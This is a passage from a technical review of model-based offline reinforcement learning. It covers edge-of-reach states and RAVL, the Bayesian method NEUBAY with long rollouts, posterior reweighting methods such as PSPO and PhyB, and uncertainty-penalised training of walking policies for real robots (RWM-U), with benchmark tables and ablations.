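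## Testing the methods with a perfect model

MOPO's theory implies that a perfect model needs no penalty. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with MuJoCo and leaving everything else unchanged. The agent still trains on short rollouts from recorded states, but every simulated step is exact. An error-free model has no predicted variance and no disagreement between ensemble members, so penalties based on either are zero. Methods that differ only in their penalties therefore become the same unpenalised algorithm.

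The table compares this algorithm with MOBILE, a 2023 successor to MOPO that uses a learned model and penalises variation in the critic's target across ensemble members. All values are normalised scores.

| Dataset | Learned model with penalty (MOBILE) | True dynamics, zero penalty |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
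| halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 ± 2.5 | 84.9 ± 17.6 |
| hopper medium | 106.6 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 11.1 |
| hopper medium-replay | 103.9 ± 1.0 | 71.5 ± 32.2 |
| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 ± 0.2 | 6.1 ± 6.8 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 ± 1.1 | 7.2 ± 1.6 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 ± 1.5 | 7.9 ± 1.9 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 ± 0.7 | 7.7 ± 2.1 |

With a perfect simulator, five of the six hopper and walker2d scores fell below 20. Halfcheetah barely changed on two of its three datasets. (Sims and colleagues list the same score for both, but they also report a 7% fall on medium, which would imply a score of about 69, so one figure is probably a misprint.) Halfcheetah had also needed little pessimism in the D4RL ablations of MOPO and RAMBO.

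On walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also mixed the learned model's next states and rewards with those of the true model in different proportions. MOPO failed as the mixture became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200.

### States that rollouts reach only at the last step

The cause lies in where the rollouts stop. Suppose that every rollout lasts two steps, that the dataset contains states A and B but not C or D, and that the agent simulates two rollouts:

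A → B → C

B → C → D

The critic trains on the separate transitions:

| Transition | State whose value the critic updates | State whose value the target uses |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | B |
| B → C | B | C |
| C → D | C | D |

The first rollout ends at C, but the second passes through it, so the critic also learns from what happens after C. D appears only as a target. If no policy can get from A or B to D in one step, the agent never gets to try an action at D, and nothing corrects the critic's estimate of D's value.

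Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state. Let ρₜ(s; π) be the probability that a rollout is in state s after t steps, when it starts from a recorded state and follows policy π. For rollouts of k steps in a deterministic model, s is edge-of-reach if

ρₖ(s; π) > 0 for some policy π, but ρₜ(s; π) = 0 for every policy and every earlier step t

A model with Gaussian predictions gives almost every state some probability, so there the definition replaces zero with a small threshold.

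A wrong guess at D can spread in four steps:

1. The critic extrapolates to D and overestimates some actions there.
2. The update Q(C, a) ← r + γQ(D, a′) copies the overestimate to C, and later updates copy it to B and A.
3. The policy moves towards actions with high Q-values, so it picks the most overestimated action at D and heads for D more often.
4. The same network represents C and D, so raising the value of C can raise the value of D as well, which raises the next target.

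The fourth step can make the values grow without limit. If the network always puts D's value 2% above C's, and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies C's value by about 1.01. After 1,000 updates it is about 17,000 times as large, even if the rewards are zero.

Sims and colleagues prove that an error ε at the last state of a k-step rollout can add γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the value estimate at step t. With five-step rollouts and γ = 0.99, 95% of the error can reach the estimate at the first step. Longer rollouts discount the error more heavily, and NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, relies on them to reduce it.

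This problem resembles the one that makes ordinary actor-critic algorithms fail on a fixed dataset, where the target uses a recorded state but an unfamiliar action. In this case, the actions are familiar because the policy chose them during the rollouts, but the state at the end of the rollout is unfamiliar. MOPO's theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that rollouts continue to the end of the episode. MOPO's penalty estimates uncertainty about the dynamics, but the problem at D is uncertainty about values, which remains even when the simulator is perfect.

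### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a task in which the agent is a point on a plane and each action moves it by a chosen amount:

s′ = s + a

Rollouts start at random points in a 4-by-4 square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The agent trains with the true dynamics, so the short rollouts are the only difference from ordinary online learning.

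Returns rose for the first 25 epochs. The policy then began to move toward states it had not visited, where the critic could overestimate values. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge of its range regardless of the reward, while the Q-values kept growing.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the experiment but supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values at only 0.4% of the states over training, but the agent now learned the task. The intervention is good causal evidence because it alters only the suspected cause. It is not a practical method, since it requires the true values.

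### Small rewards and exploding Q-values on D4RL

The evidence on D4RL is less direct. Sims and colleagues trained agents in a learned model without a penalty and compared the model's predicted rewards with the true rewards.

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

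The Q-values nevertheless grew beyond 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 4 at every step gives a return of only 400, and a return of 10¹⁰ would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The model predicted no rewards near that size, so inflated rewards cannot explain the growth. An offline user could detect a failure this extreme without any real trials by comparing the Q-values with the largest return that the rewards allow.

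The comparison does not rule out model error as part of the problem. The model could predict a plausible reward but an impossible next state. If this happens at the end of a rollout, the critic must estimate the value of a state on which it has never been updated. Model errors can therefore increase the number of such states.

### Pessimism through an ensemble of critics

Sims and colleagues address the problem by making the critic pessimistic where it has not learned the values. They borrow the technique from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021), which uses it without a dynamics model.

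SAC commonly trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. An and colleagues increased the number to N and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random actions, the target for every critic is

r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

On recorded actions, training pulls the critics towards the same values. On unfamiliar actions their estimates spread out, and the lowest falls well below the average. If the estimates are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

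expected minimum = m − cσ

where c is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. The number of critics therefore acts as a penalty weight. Suppose ten critics give a familiar action a mean value of 100 with σ = 1, and an unfamiliar one a mean of 110 with σ = 20. The expected minimums are 98.5 and 79.2, so the policy prefers the familiar action.

On the halfcheetah medium data, An and colleagues found that ten critics penalised random actions much more heavily than the behaviour policy's actions throughout training. With enough critics, SAC-N beat CQL by a large margin, but it needed 500 on hopper medium. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the large ensemble as SAC-N's weakness.

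An and colleagues traced this need to critics that slope the same way. Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action a, and let gᵢ be the slope of critic i with respect to the action. For a nearby action, at a small distance k in direction w,

Qᵢ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k⟨w, gᵢ⟩

The variance between critics is then k² times the variance of ⟨w, gᵢ⟩. If the slopes are nearly identical, the critics give the new action nearly the same value, even if that value is wrong, and taking the minimum hardly lowers it.

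The second method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that pushes the critics' slopes apart. For slopes of length 1, the total variance equals 1 minus the squared length of the average slope, so EDAC makes the average slope as short as possible. This reduced the number of critics to as little as a tenth. The added spread comes partly from the loss, so it is not a calibrated measure of the critics' uncertainty.

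### RAVL and what it leaves the policy free to do

Reach-aware value learning (RAVL), the method of Sims and colleagues, keeps MBPO's short rollouts, drops the penalty on dynamics uncertainty and uses EDAC's critics. It uses ten critics on every D4RL locomotion dataset except hopper medium-expert, where it uses 30. Even 100 critics increased running time by only about 1%. On the two-dimensional task, the critics' value estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL learned about as well as the agent that received the correct values.

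Taking the same minimum over critics restricts the policy less in RAVL than in EDAC because the critics train on different data. EDAC's critics train only on recorded actions, so they disagree when the target uses an action from the current policy that the behaviour policy would not have chosen. EDAC therefore discourages any large departure from recorded behaviour. RAVL's critics also train on rollouts from the current policy, so they should disagree mainly when the next state is unlike any state where their values have been updated. A new action is therefore acceptable if it leads to a state from which the rollouts can continue.

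| Dataset | EDAC, no model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 65.9 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 61.3 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 106.3 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper medium | 101.6 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper medium-replay | 101.0 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper medium-expert | 110.7 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium | 92.5 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
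| walker2d medium-replay | 87.1 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 114.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, RAVL averages 96.0 on these nine datasets, while the unpenalised algorithm averages 38.5. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on EDAC's diversity term for this test, but that advantage is small compared with the 57.5-point gap.

With a learned model, the benefits are more modest. Over all twelve locomotion datasets, including the random ones, RAVL averages 77.3, EDAC 76.0 and MOBILE 80.0. RAVL's clearest gains over EDAC are on halfcheetah medium and medium-replay, where it used five-step rollouts. On the six hopper and walker2d datasets in the table, it used single-step rollouts, so the policy could try a new action but not act again from the state it reached. That may be why the rollouts helped little there. RAVL also has settings to tune, including a diversity weight.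 Sims and colleagues describe it as insensitive to this weight, but on halfcheetah medium-replay the score ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 across the three values they tried.

On eight image-based datasets, RAVL raised the average score from 35.5 to 37.6. In these tests it still used a penalty on model disagreement, because removing the penalty made the results worse.

### Whether earlier penalties worked by accident

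Sims and colleagues argue from these results that earlier penalties, designed to counter model errors, helped mainly by discouraging the policy from reaching edge-of-reach states. Far from the data, model uncertainty should increase and edge-of-reach states should become more common, so penalizing one would partly penalize the other.

They measured the overlap by correlating MOPO's penalty with the variance between RAVL's critics. The correlation was 0.49 on hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah medium. In a linear fit, one quantity would account for about 24%, 18% and 7% of the variation in the other. The two penalties overlap, but MOPO mostly penalises something else, and the correlations cannot show whether the overlapping part or the rest improved the policy.

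RAVL's scores with a learned model are stronger evidence, because it came close to MOBILE without penalising model uncertainty. The remaining model errors therefore did little to hurt performance on these datasets. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that this may be peculiar to the benchmarks, where learned models are highly accurate. They suggest combining RAVL with a penalty on dynamics uncertainty when the model is less accurate, since both problems could then occur together.

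The claim that all existing penalty methods fail is also too broad. MOReL's penalty does vanish with a perfect model, but its rollouts last 400 or 500 steps, so with γ = 0.99, less than 2% of an error at the last state would reach the first. RAMBO's ablation is harder to explain. With its adversary switched off, RAMBO ran five-step rollouts in a learned model without a penalty and still scored 86.9 on walker2d medium, where the unpenalised algorithm with true dynamics scored 7.2. Evidently, short rollouts without a penalty do not always cause a collapse. RAMBO trains on equal amounts of recorded and simulated data, which may have stabilised its critics, but this is a guess.

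Later work supports the mechanism more clearly than it supports the claim about accidental penalties. Ni and colleagues extended the proof to policies that remember the past. When they removed the penalty and used their strictest rule for stopping rollouts, scores fell to near zero on 16 datasets, and the critic severely overestimated the returns.

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ADM-v2*, varied the penalty and the rollout length together on hopper medium. They tested an ordinary ensemble and their own model, also called ADM-v2, which predicts several steps ahead directly from a sequence of actions. This slows compounding error enough for rollouts of 1,000 steps. The table gives normalised scores for the smallest and largest of their nine penalty weights.

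| Model | Penalty weight | 1 step | 5 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-v2 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| ADM-v2 | 50 | 1.1 | 68.5 | 107.5 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.05 | 1.8 | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 50 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 103.8 |

With single-step rollouts, no penalty weight worked. The ordinary ensemble never scored above 1.8, and ADM-v2 never scored above 11.5. If penalties on model uncertainty reliably kept the policy away from edge-of-reach states, a heavier penalty should have helped.

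At 1,000 steps, the rollouts cover whole episodes, and discounting removes almost all the error from the last state. The heavier penalty still raised the score by 38 points for ADM-v2 and 60 for the ensemble. Truncated rollouts can't explain this, so the penalty was probably protecting the policy from model errors, as intended. Ni and colleagues also found that adding a penalty to their long rollouts on the same dataset raised the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

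These scores come from a single dataset and vary irregularly between neighbouring settings. With five-step rollouts, for example, the ensemble scored 22.9 at a weight of 0.05, 104.3 at 0.1 and 53.1 at 0.5. But Lin and colleagues also ran MOPO on all twelve locomotion datasets, and its average score fell from 70.3 with short rollouts to 36.5 with full-length ones. Longer rollouts reduce the dependence on untrained values, but they also let the errors of an ordinary ensemble compound over more steps.

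## NEUBAY, long rollouts without a penalty

Long rollouts make the critic depend less on values it has never trained, and Ni and colleagues use them to train without an uncertainty penalty. Their method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), trains a policy to do well on average over the models that fit the data. The policy has a memory, so it can infer after deployment which of those models the real environment resembles.

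### Averaging over models instead of guarding against the worst

The Bayesian objective replaces pessimism's worst case with an average over the plausible models:

maximise over π the average of J(π, m), with m drawn from P(m | data)

The posterior, P(m | data), is the probability of each model given the data. Ni and colleagues call this attitude neutral because it neither seeks uncertainty nor avoids it. They accept that pessimism limits overestimation and unsafe extrapolation, but object that it also lowers average performance and steers the policy away from actions that may be very good but that the dataset barely covers.

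Under the Bayesian objective, the best policy takes the whole history as input, because the true model is unknown but stays the same for the whole episode, and every transition gives evidence about it. In a fully known environment, the current state is enough to choose the best action. A walking robot whose first steps slip, for example, could infer that the floor is slippery and shorten its stride. Its network weights stay fixed after deployment, so it adapts only through memory.

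### A bandit with one unrecorded arm

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two arms and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. In an ensemble of reward models trained on this data, the predictions differed little for arm 0 and about ten times as much for arm 1.

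A large enough penalty determines the agent's choice before it has pulled either arm. Suppose the ensemble predicts an average of 0.5 for both arms, with a disagreement of 0.02 for arm 0 and 0.2 for arm 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the arms are worth 0.48 and 0.30, so the penalised agent always pulls arm 0. The Bayesian agent trains on some ensemble members that predict more than 0.5 for arm 1 and others that predict less. It learns to try arm 1 briefly at the start of each episode and then commit to whichever arm looks better.

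In the tests, arm 1 gave a reward with a probability of 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99, and each episode lasted 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent collected slightly less reward than the penalised one when arm 1 was worse than arm 0, and clearly more when it was better. To show roughly how large the amounts are, the table gives the expected total reward for an agent that pulls arm 1 ten times, then keeps pulling it if it gave a reward more than five times and otherwise switches to arm 0. These values are calculated for this simple rule, not measured on the trained agent.

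| Chance that arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Ten trial pulls of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

The trial raises the average reward over the five cases from 50 to 62.3, and never lowers the reward in any one case by more than about 5. The loss is small because a bad pull yields no reward but does no further harm.

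When errors are dangerous, a single trial can be disastrous. Suppose arm 1 either gives a reward 99% of the time or breaks the machine on the first pull, which ends the episode with nothing. If the posterior gives the good case a probability of 60%, trying the arm has an average return of about 59, so the Bayesian agent tries it. If that probability is right, the agent loses everything in 40% of such episodes, while the penalised agent collects its 50 every time. The 60% is also unsupported by data, since the networks' predictions for arm 1 depend on their random starting weights and on how they extrapolate. If no network predicts a breakdown, the agent doesn't account for one. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggest bringing back an uncertainty penalty in safety-critical ones.

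They also prove that the Bayesian policy can beat the pessimistic one by a definite margin. The proof compares a model's average squared error along the policy's path with its error on the data. Suppose one plausible model has an error of 0.02 on the path and 0.01 on the data, a ratio of 2. Another matches the truth exactly on the data but has an error of 0.5 on the path, so its ratio is infinite. The pessimistic analysis uses the worst ratio and can promise nothing here. The Bayesian analysis averages the errors before dividing. If the second model has a probability of 10%, the ratio is

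(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 7.6

The theorem shows only that such cases exist, using a bandit built for the purpose, and it assumes that the posterior includes the true model.

### Why removing the penalty calls for long rollouts

A bandit has no dynamics, so its rollouts can run to the end of the episode without compounding error. In larger problems, earlier methods kept rollouts short and used a penalty to limit the critic's overestimates. With short rollouts and no penalty, the overestimates at edge-of-reach states go uncorrected.

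Ni and colleagues' remedy follows from the target that a rollout of H steps gives for its first action:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(h_H, a_H)

Here h_H is the history at the end of the rollout and a_H the action the policy would take next. The rewards come from the model and the last term from the critic. In their version of Sims and colleagues' error bound, the update j steps after the start adds an error of up to δⱼ. If the critic is wrong by ε at the end of the rollout, the error at the start is then at most

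Σⱼ γʲδⱼ + γᴴε

With γ = 0.99, if the critic overestimates the value at the end of a rollout by 1,000, the error can add 526 to the starting value estimate after 64 steps, 76 after 256 and only 6 after 512. In a long rollout, predicted rewards therefore replace most of the critic's estimate. The bound measures error relative to the policy's value in the model, so it excludes errors in the model itself. These errors matter more in longer rollouts because more of the estimate comes from the model.

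Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY keeps the critic's value estimate when it cuts a rollout short. Stopping therefore carries no penalty, so the policy is not directly trained to avoid states where rollouts stop.

### How NEUBAY keeps long rollouts usable

NEUBAY trains 128 probabilistic networks and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions. Each rollout starts at a random point in a recorded episode, and the policy receives the real history up to that point. One of these 100 networks then simulates the entire rollout, because the Bayesian objective treats the model as fixed for the episode. Using one network also matters because a policy can learn to identify a model only if it stays the same.

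After every step, NEUBAY measures the standard deviation of the mean predictions across all 100 ensemble members. The rollout stops when this disagreement exceeds its largest value on the dataset. Unlike MACURA, NEUBAY has no cap on rollout length except the length of a real episode. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length ranged from 64 to 512 steps.

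Two changes to the networks make such long rollouts practical. The first is layer normalisation in the dynamics model, which rescales the values inside a network so that their size stays fixed. If the last hidden layer has k units and the output weights have size ‖W‖, the predicted state can move by at most √k‖W‖ in one step and H√k‖W‖ in H steps. This limit grows linearly with the number of steps, while errors in an ordinary network can grow exponentially. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded action sequences through their models in 18 tests. The largest errors exploded in 16 of the tests without layer normalisation and in none with it. The limit keeps predictions within a plausible range but doesn't make them accurate, since a simulated robot can still drift in the wrong direction.

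The second change gives the actor and the critic each a recurrent network that condenses the history into a running summary and can carry information across a whole episode. These networks learn much more slowly than the rest of the agent, because a tiny change in their weights can greatly alter the summary of a long history.

Disagreement can be less accurate as a stopping rule than as a penalty. Its rank correlation with the model's error was below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 tests, but Ni and colleagues argue that this matters less for NEUBAY, which needs only the severe errors to lie beyond the threshold. However, nothing discourages the policy from exploiting errors below the threshold. Memory could make this easier, since a policy that can tell which member it is in can learn that member's mistakes. Averaging over 100 members protects best against errors that the policy can't tell apart.

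NEUBAY also keeps some caution in its critic targets. It trains ten critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target, which can lead to mild underestimation. Ni and colleagues regard this as a general stabiliser borrowed from online learning. When they replaced it with ordinary SAC as a check, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to about 70. SAC also takes the lower of two estimates, so the check doesn't show what would happen without taking a minimum at all.

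### Benchmark standings in 2026

NEUBAY comes close to the best pessimistic methods on D4RL locomotion but does not surpass them. The table gives average scores over the twelve datasets for methods in Ni and colleagues' comparison. ADMPO is the predecessor of ADM-v2, and VIPO trains its model to match the data on both the next state and the behaviour policy's values.

| Method | Main protection against errors | Average score |
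|---|---|---|
| CQL | Lower Q-values for unfamiliar actions | 61.6 |
| COMBO | Lower Q-values for simulated states and actions | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | A model trained against the policy | 68.9 |
| MOPO, retuned | Penalty on predicted variance | 70.3 |
| EDAC | Minimum over many critics | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | Penalty on variation in the critic's target | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | Long rollouts that stop at high disagreement | 80.1 |
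| ADMPO | A model that predicts several steps at once | 81.0 |
| SUMO | Penalty on distance from the data | 81.5 |
| VIPO | A model trained to agree on values | 83.6 |

The top five averages are within four points of each other. Most come from the methods' own papers, where training lengths range from one to three million updates. COMBO's average comes from the older version of the datasets. Ni and colleagues chose two settings per dataset by running policies in the true environment, as most of their competitors did. The comparison does not include MOReL.

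The averages also don't show how much NEUBAY's scores varied between training runs. On walker2d medium it averaged 106.4, the best score in the comparison, but with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs. On hopper random it scored 24.5 ± 28.5. VIPO's standard deviation was below 2 on every dataset. This difference matters to someone who deploys a single trained policy.

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets from four groups of tasks, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by coverage and by the quality of the recorded behaviour. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This roughly fits the bandit example, in which the Bayesian agent gains most when the recorded actions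 are poor. On NeoRL, a set of similar locomotion tasks with narrower data, NEUBAY averaged 64.7, below VIPO's 73.3.

NEUBAY's worst failure was on AntMaze, where it averaged about 29, against 64.9 for the best model-based method, and scored almost nothing in the large mazes. The ant often stayed near its starting point or ran into walls. An agent that never reaches the goal in simulation gets no reward to learn from. Ni and colleagues also point to the difficulty of modelling contact with the walls over long rollouts.

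### Ablations of length, penalty and memory

The stopping threshold affected NEUBAY's scores more than anything else Ni and colleagues varied. They set it to the largest disagreement in the dataset and to lower percentiles, and they also tried fixed rollout lengths in place of the stopping rule.

| Stopping rule | Average score, D4RL locomotion |
|---|---|
| Largest disagreement in the dataset (quantile 1.0) | 80.1 |
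| Quantile 0.999 | 69.6 |
| Quantile 0.99 | 45.1 |
| Quantile 0.9 | 22.5 |
| Fixed length of 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Fixed length of 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Fixed length of 3 steps | 14.8 |

Small changes in the quantile have a large effect because a rollout must pass the test at every step. If simulated steps were like recorded ones and independent of each other, a threshold at the 0.9 quantile would stop a rollout after about 10 steps on average, and one at 0.99 after about 100. In both parts of the table, the shortest rollouts did worst. Stopping at high disagreement beat a fixed 256 steps by about ten points, so the uncertainty estimate adds a benefit beyond rollout length. Most of that gap comes from three hopper and walker2d datasets, including walker2d medium. The average also depended on the number of networks, falling to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5.

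Ni and colleagues then added a penalty back. They divided the disagreement by its average on the dataset, so a weight of 1 subtracts 1 from the reward on a typical recorded transition.

| Penalty weight | All twelve datasets | hopper random | hopper medium | hopper medium-replay | walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 24.5 | 54.2 | 110.6 | 106.4 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 110.9 | 96.6 |
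| 0.2 | 80.4 | 40.1 | 105.8 | 97.6 | 77.9 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 31.6 | 74.0 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 18.8 | 64.8 | 28.8 | 81.9 |

On average, a small penalty barely changed the score and a large one lowered it, but the effects on individual datasets were large in both directions. A weight of 0.2 nearly doubled the score on hopper medium and lowered it by 28 points on walker2d medium. Using the best weight for each dataset would give an average of about 87, higher than VIPO's, but finding those weights requires trials in the real environment. So pessimism still helps on some datasets, but these results don't show how an offline user could tell in advance which ones. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the average over four mazes from 43.2 to 5.0.

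On D4RL locomotion, the test of memory does not fit the Bayesian account well. A version of NEUBAY whose policy saw only the current state averaged 75.8. The whole loss came from hopper medium-replay, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other eleven datasets the memoryless policy did slightly better, averaging 78.4 against 77.4, and it also did better on NeoRL. Ni and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the dynamics is mild in these tasks and that a single observation may often reveal which ensemble member is running. Either way, the locomotion scores are good evidence for long rollouts but only weak evidence that a policy adapts usefully after deployment. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where removing it cut the average over the four mazes from 43.2 to 1.3.

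### Reweighting the models

Other work from 2026 keeps the idea of a distribution over models but changes the weights. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, start with ten equally likely models and update their probabilities during training. Their method, PSPO, computes the target r + γV(s′) under each model and scores the model by F, the average squared difference between this target and the critic's current Q-value. It then sets

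probability of a model ∝ exp(−βF)

With β = 1, two models with scores of 0 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27%. PSPO samples models from this distribution to generate transitions. It uses no uncertainty penalty, but its objective has an extra term that pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy, which makes PSPO less neutral than NEUBAY.

PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for Guo and colleagues' pessimism-modulated method. On the twelve datasets in the NEUBAY comparison, its average is 84.0, about the same as VIPO's. Both parts of PSPO contributed. Keeping the ten models equally likely cut the score on hopper medium by 68%, and removing the pull towards the behaviour policy cut the score on walker2d expert by 79%.

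PSPO's models consistently predicted higher returns than the policy actually achieved. Lin and colleagues present this as a sign that the method avoids excessive pessimism, and the real returns did keep rising during training. But a user who had only the predictions would overestimate the policy's returns. The weighting is also partly circular, because the critic is trained partly on simulated transitions and then used to weight the models that produced them. A model could gain weight because the critic has learned its errors. On halfcheetah, the weights were so uneven that the ten models were effectively two or fewer, which leaves little of the averaging that motivates the Bayesian approach.

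Hongqiang Lin, who led the work on PSPO, is also the first author of *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, which stays closer to pessimism. Its method, PhyB, ranks the models at each state and action by the value of the next states they predict, keeps the k lowest, and weights the lowest most heavily. If three models remain, with values of 8, 9 and 10, weights proportional to exp(−value) produce an average of about 8.4, compared with 8 for the worst case and 9 for the plain average. PhyB uses more of the ensemble than Guo and colleagues' method, which continues with a single model, so it can adjust its pessimism more finely. With one fixed group of settings, PhyB outperformed earlier methods on D4RL and on tasks with random dynamics.

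### HiP3 and the choice of pessimism after deployment

An agent that can keep learning after deployment need not settle on one level of pessimism beforehand. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an experiment on four policies trained offline, ranging from one that maximised predicted return to one that minimised uncertainty. After further training online, the most pessimistic policy did best if the task was unchanged, but the most optimistic did best if the dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four more controlled settings.

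The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a whole set of policies offline. It treats predicted return and certainty as two separate objectives, with certainty defined as

exp(−u/1.5)

where u is the model's uncertainty, so the score is 1 when u is zero and falls towards 0 as u grows. Each policy aims for a different ratio between the two objectives. Training MOPO with a range of penalty weights would be simpler, but a weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises when the possible combinations of return and certainty form a non-convex set.

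Online, a simple learning rule estimates from the current state which policy will earn the most reward. HiP3 acts with that policy for one step and trains it further on the result. On D4RL tasks, HiP3 had the best average among the online and offline-to-online methods compared, and it led most clearly on the changed tasks. But like the Bayesian agent with its second arm, HiP3 learns which policy suits the task by acting in the real environment, including with its optimistic policies.

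## RWM-U and ensemble penalties on a legged robot

Nearly all the offline policies described so far have run only in simulation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter used an ensemble penalty to train walking policies from recorded data, then ran them on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The policies make the robots walk at a commanded velocity. To their knowledge, this was the first successful deployment of offline model-based reinforcement learning on physical hardware. They call the system RWM-U, but the first version of the paper called it RWM-O. In November 2026, an independent researcher, Joyjeet Singh, tested RWM-U's uncertainty estimates in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*.

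### A recurrent model trained on its own predictions

RWM-U adds an ensemble to the dynamics model from *Robotic World Model* (2025), by the same three researchers. For the legged robot ANYmal D, the state consists of 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, and the position, speed and torque of each of 12 joints. An action sets 12 target joint positions, and the robot receives a new action every 0.02 seconds. The model is a recurrent network that predicts the next state from a summary of the last 32 steps.

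Training imitates the way the model will later run:

1. The network reads 32 recorded states and actions.
2. It predicts the next state and takes this prediction as its next input, together with the recorded action.
3. It continues in this way for eight steps.
4. The loss compares all eight predictions with the recorded states.

The usual alternative, teacher forcing, gives the network the true state before every prediction. The network is therefore never trained to predict from its own slightly wrong output, which it has to do throughout a rollout.

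Singh rebuilt the model and confirmed the benefit on held-out data. The models were trained on eight of ten recorded episodes and tested on the other two, rotating until each episode had been tested once. Over 368 steps, the average error with teacher forcing was 5.9 times as large as without it, and it was larger on all ten episodes. On one pair of test episodes, the teacher-forced model did worse than always predicting the average state. Teacher forcing was slightly more accurate for predictions one step ahead, the task it trains the model to do.

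### PPO with a penalty on disagreement

In RWM-U, five small networks, called heads, read the recurrent network's summary. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every component of the next state. The penalty u is the standard deviation of the five means, combined into one number, and the policy trains on MOPO's penalised reward, r − λu. (The paper's formula has a variance, but the first author confirmed to Singh that the standard deviation in the released code is the intended quantity.)

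The policy is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects experience with the current policy, makes actions that did better than expected more probable, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Li, Krause and Hutter chose PPO over SAC because roboticists have found it more reliable for walking, for reasons that researchers still debate. PPO needs new experience after every round of updates, and offline only the model can supply it. In each of 2,500 rounds, 4,096 simulated robots walk for up to 100 steps. The total is up to about a billion steps, or nearly eight months of walking, which gives the policy many chances to exploit errors in the model. The combination of PPO with MOPO's uncertainty penalty is called MOPO-PPO.

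### Baselines and the penalty weight

Li, Krause and Hutter first compared MOPO-PPO with MBPO, MBPO-PPO, MOPO and CQL in a physics simulator. The first three of these allow a fairly direct test of the penalty. MBPO and MBPO-PPO use the model without a penalty and train with SAC and PPO respectively, while MOPO combines the penalty with SAC. The tasks were reaching with a robot arm, walking with ANYmal D and walking with the G1, each with random, medium, expert and mixed data.

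CQL and the SAC-based methods were competitive on the arm but much weaker at walking. The methods without a penalty produced overconfident policies. These did little harm on the arm when the data covered the task well, but they led to falls and collisions in the walking tasks. MOPO-PPO did best overall, and its lead was clearest on the two walking robots. MBPO-PPO uses the same optimiser, so PPO alone can't explain that lead.

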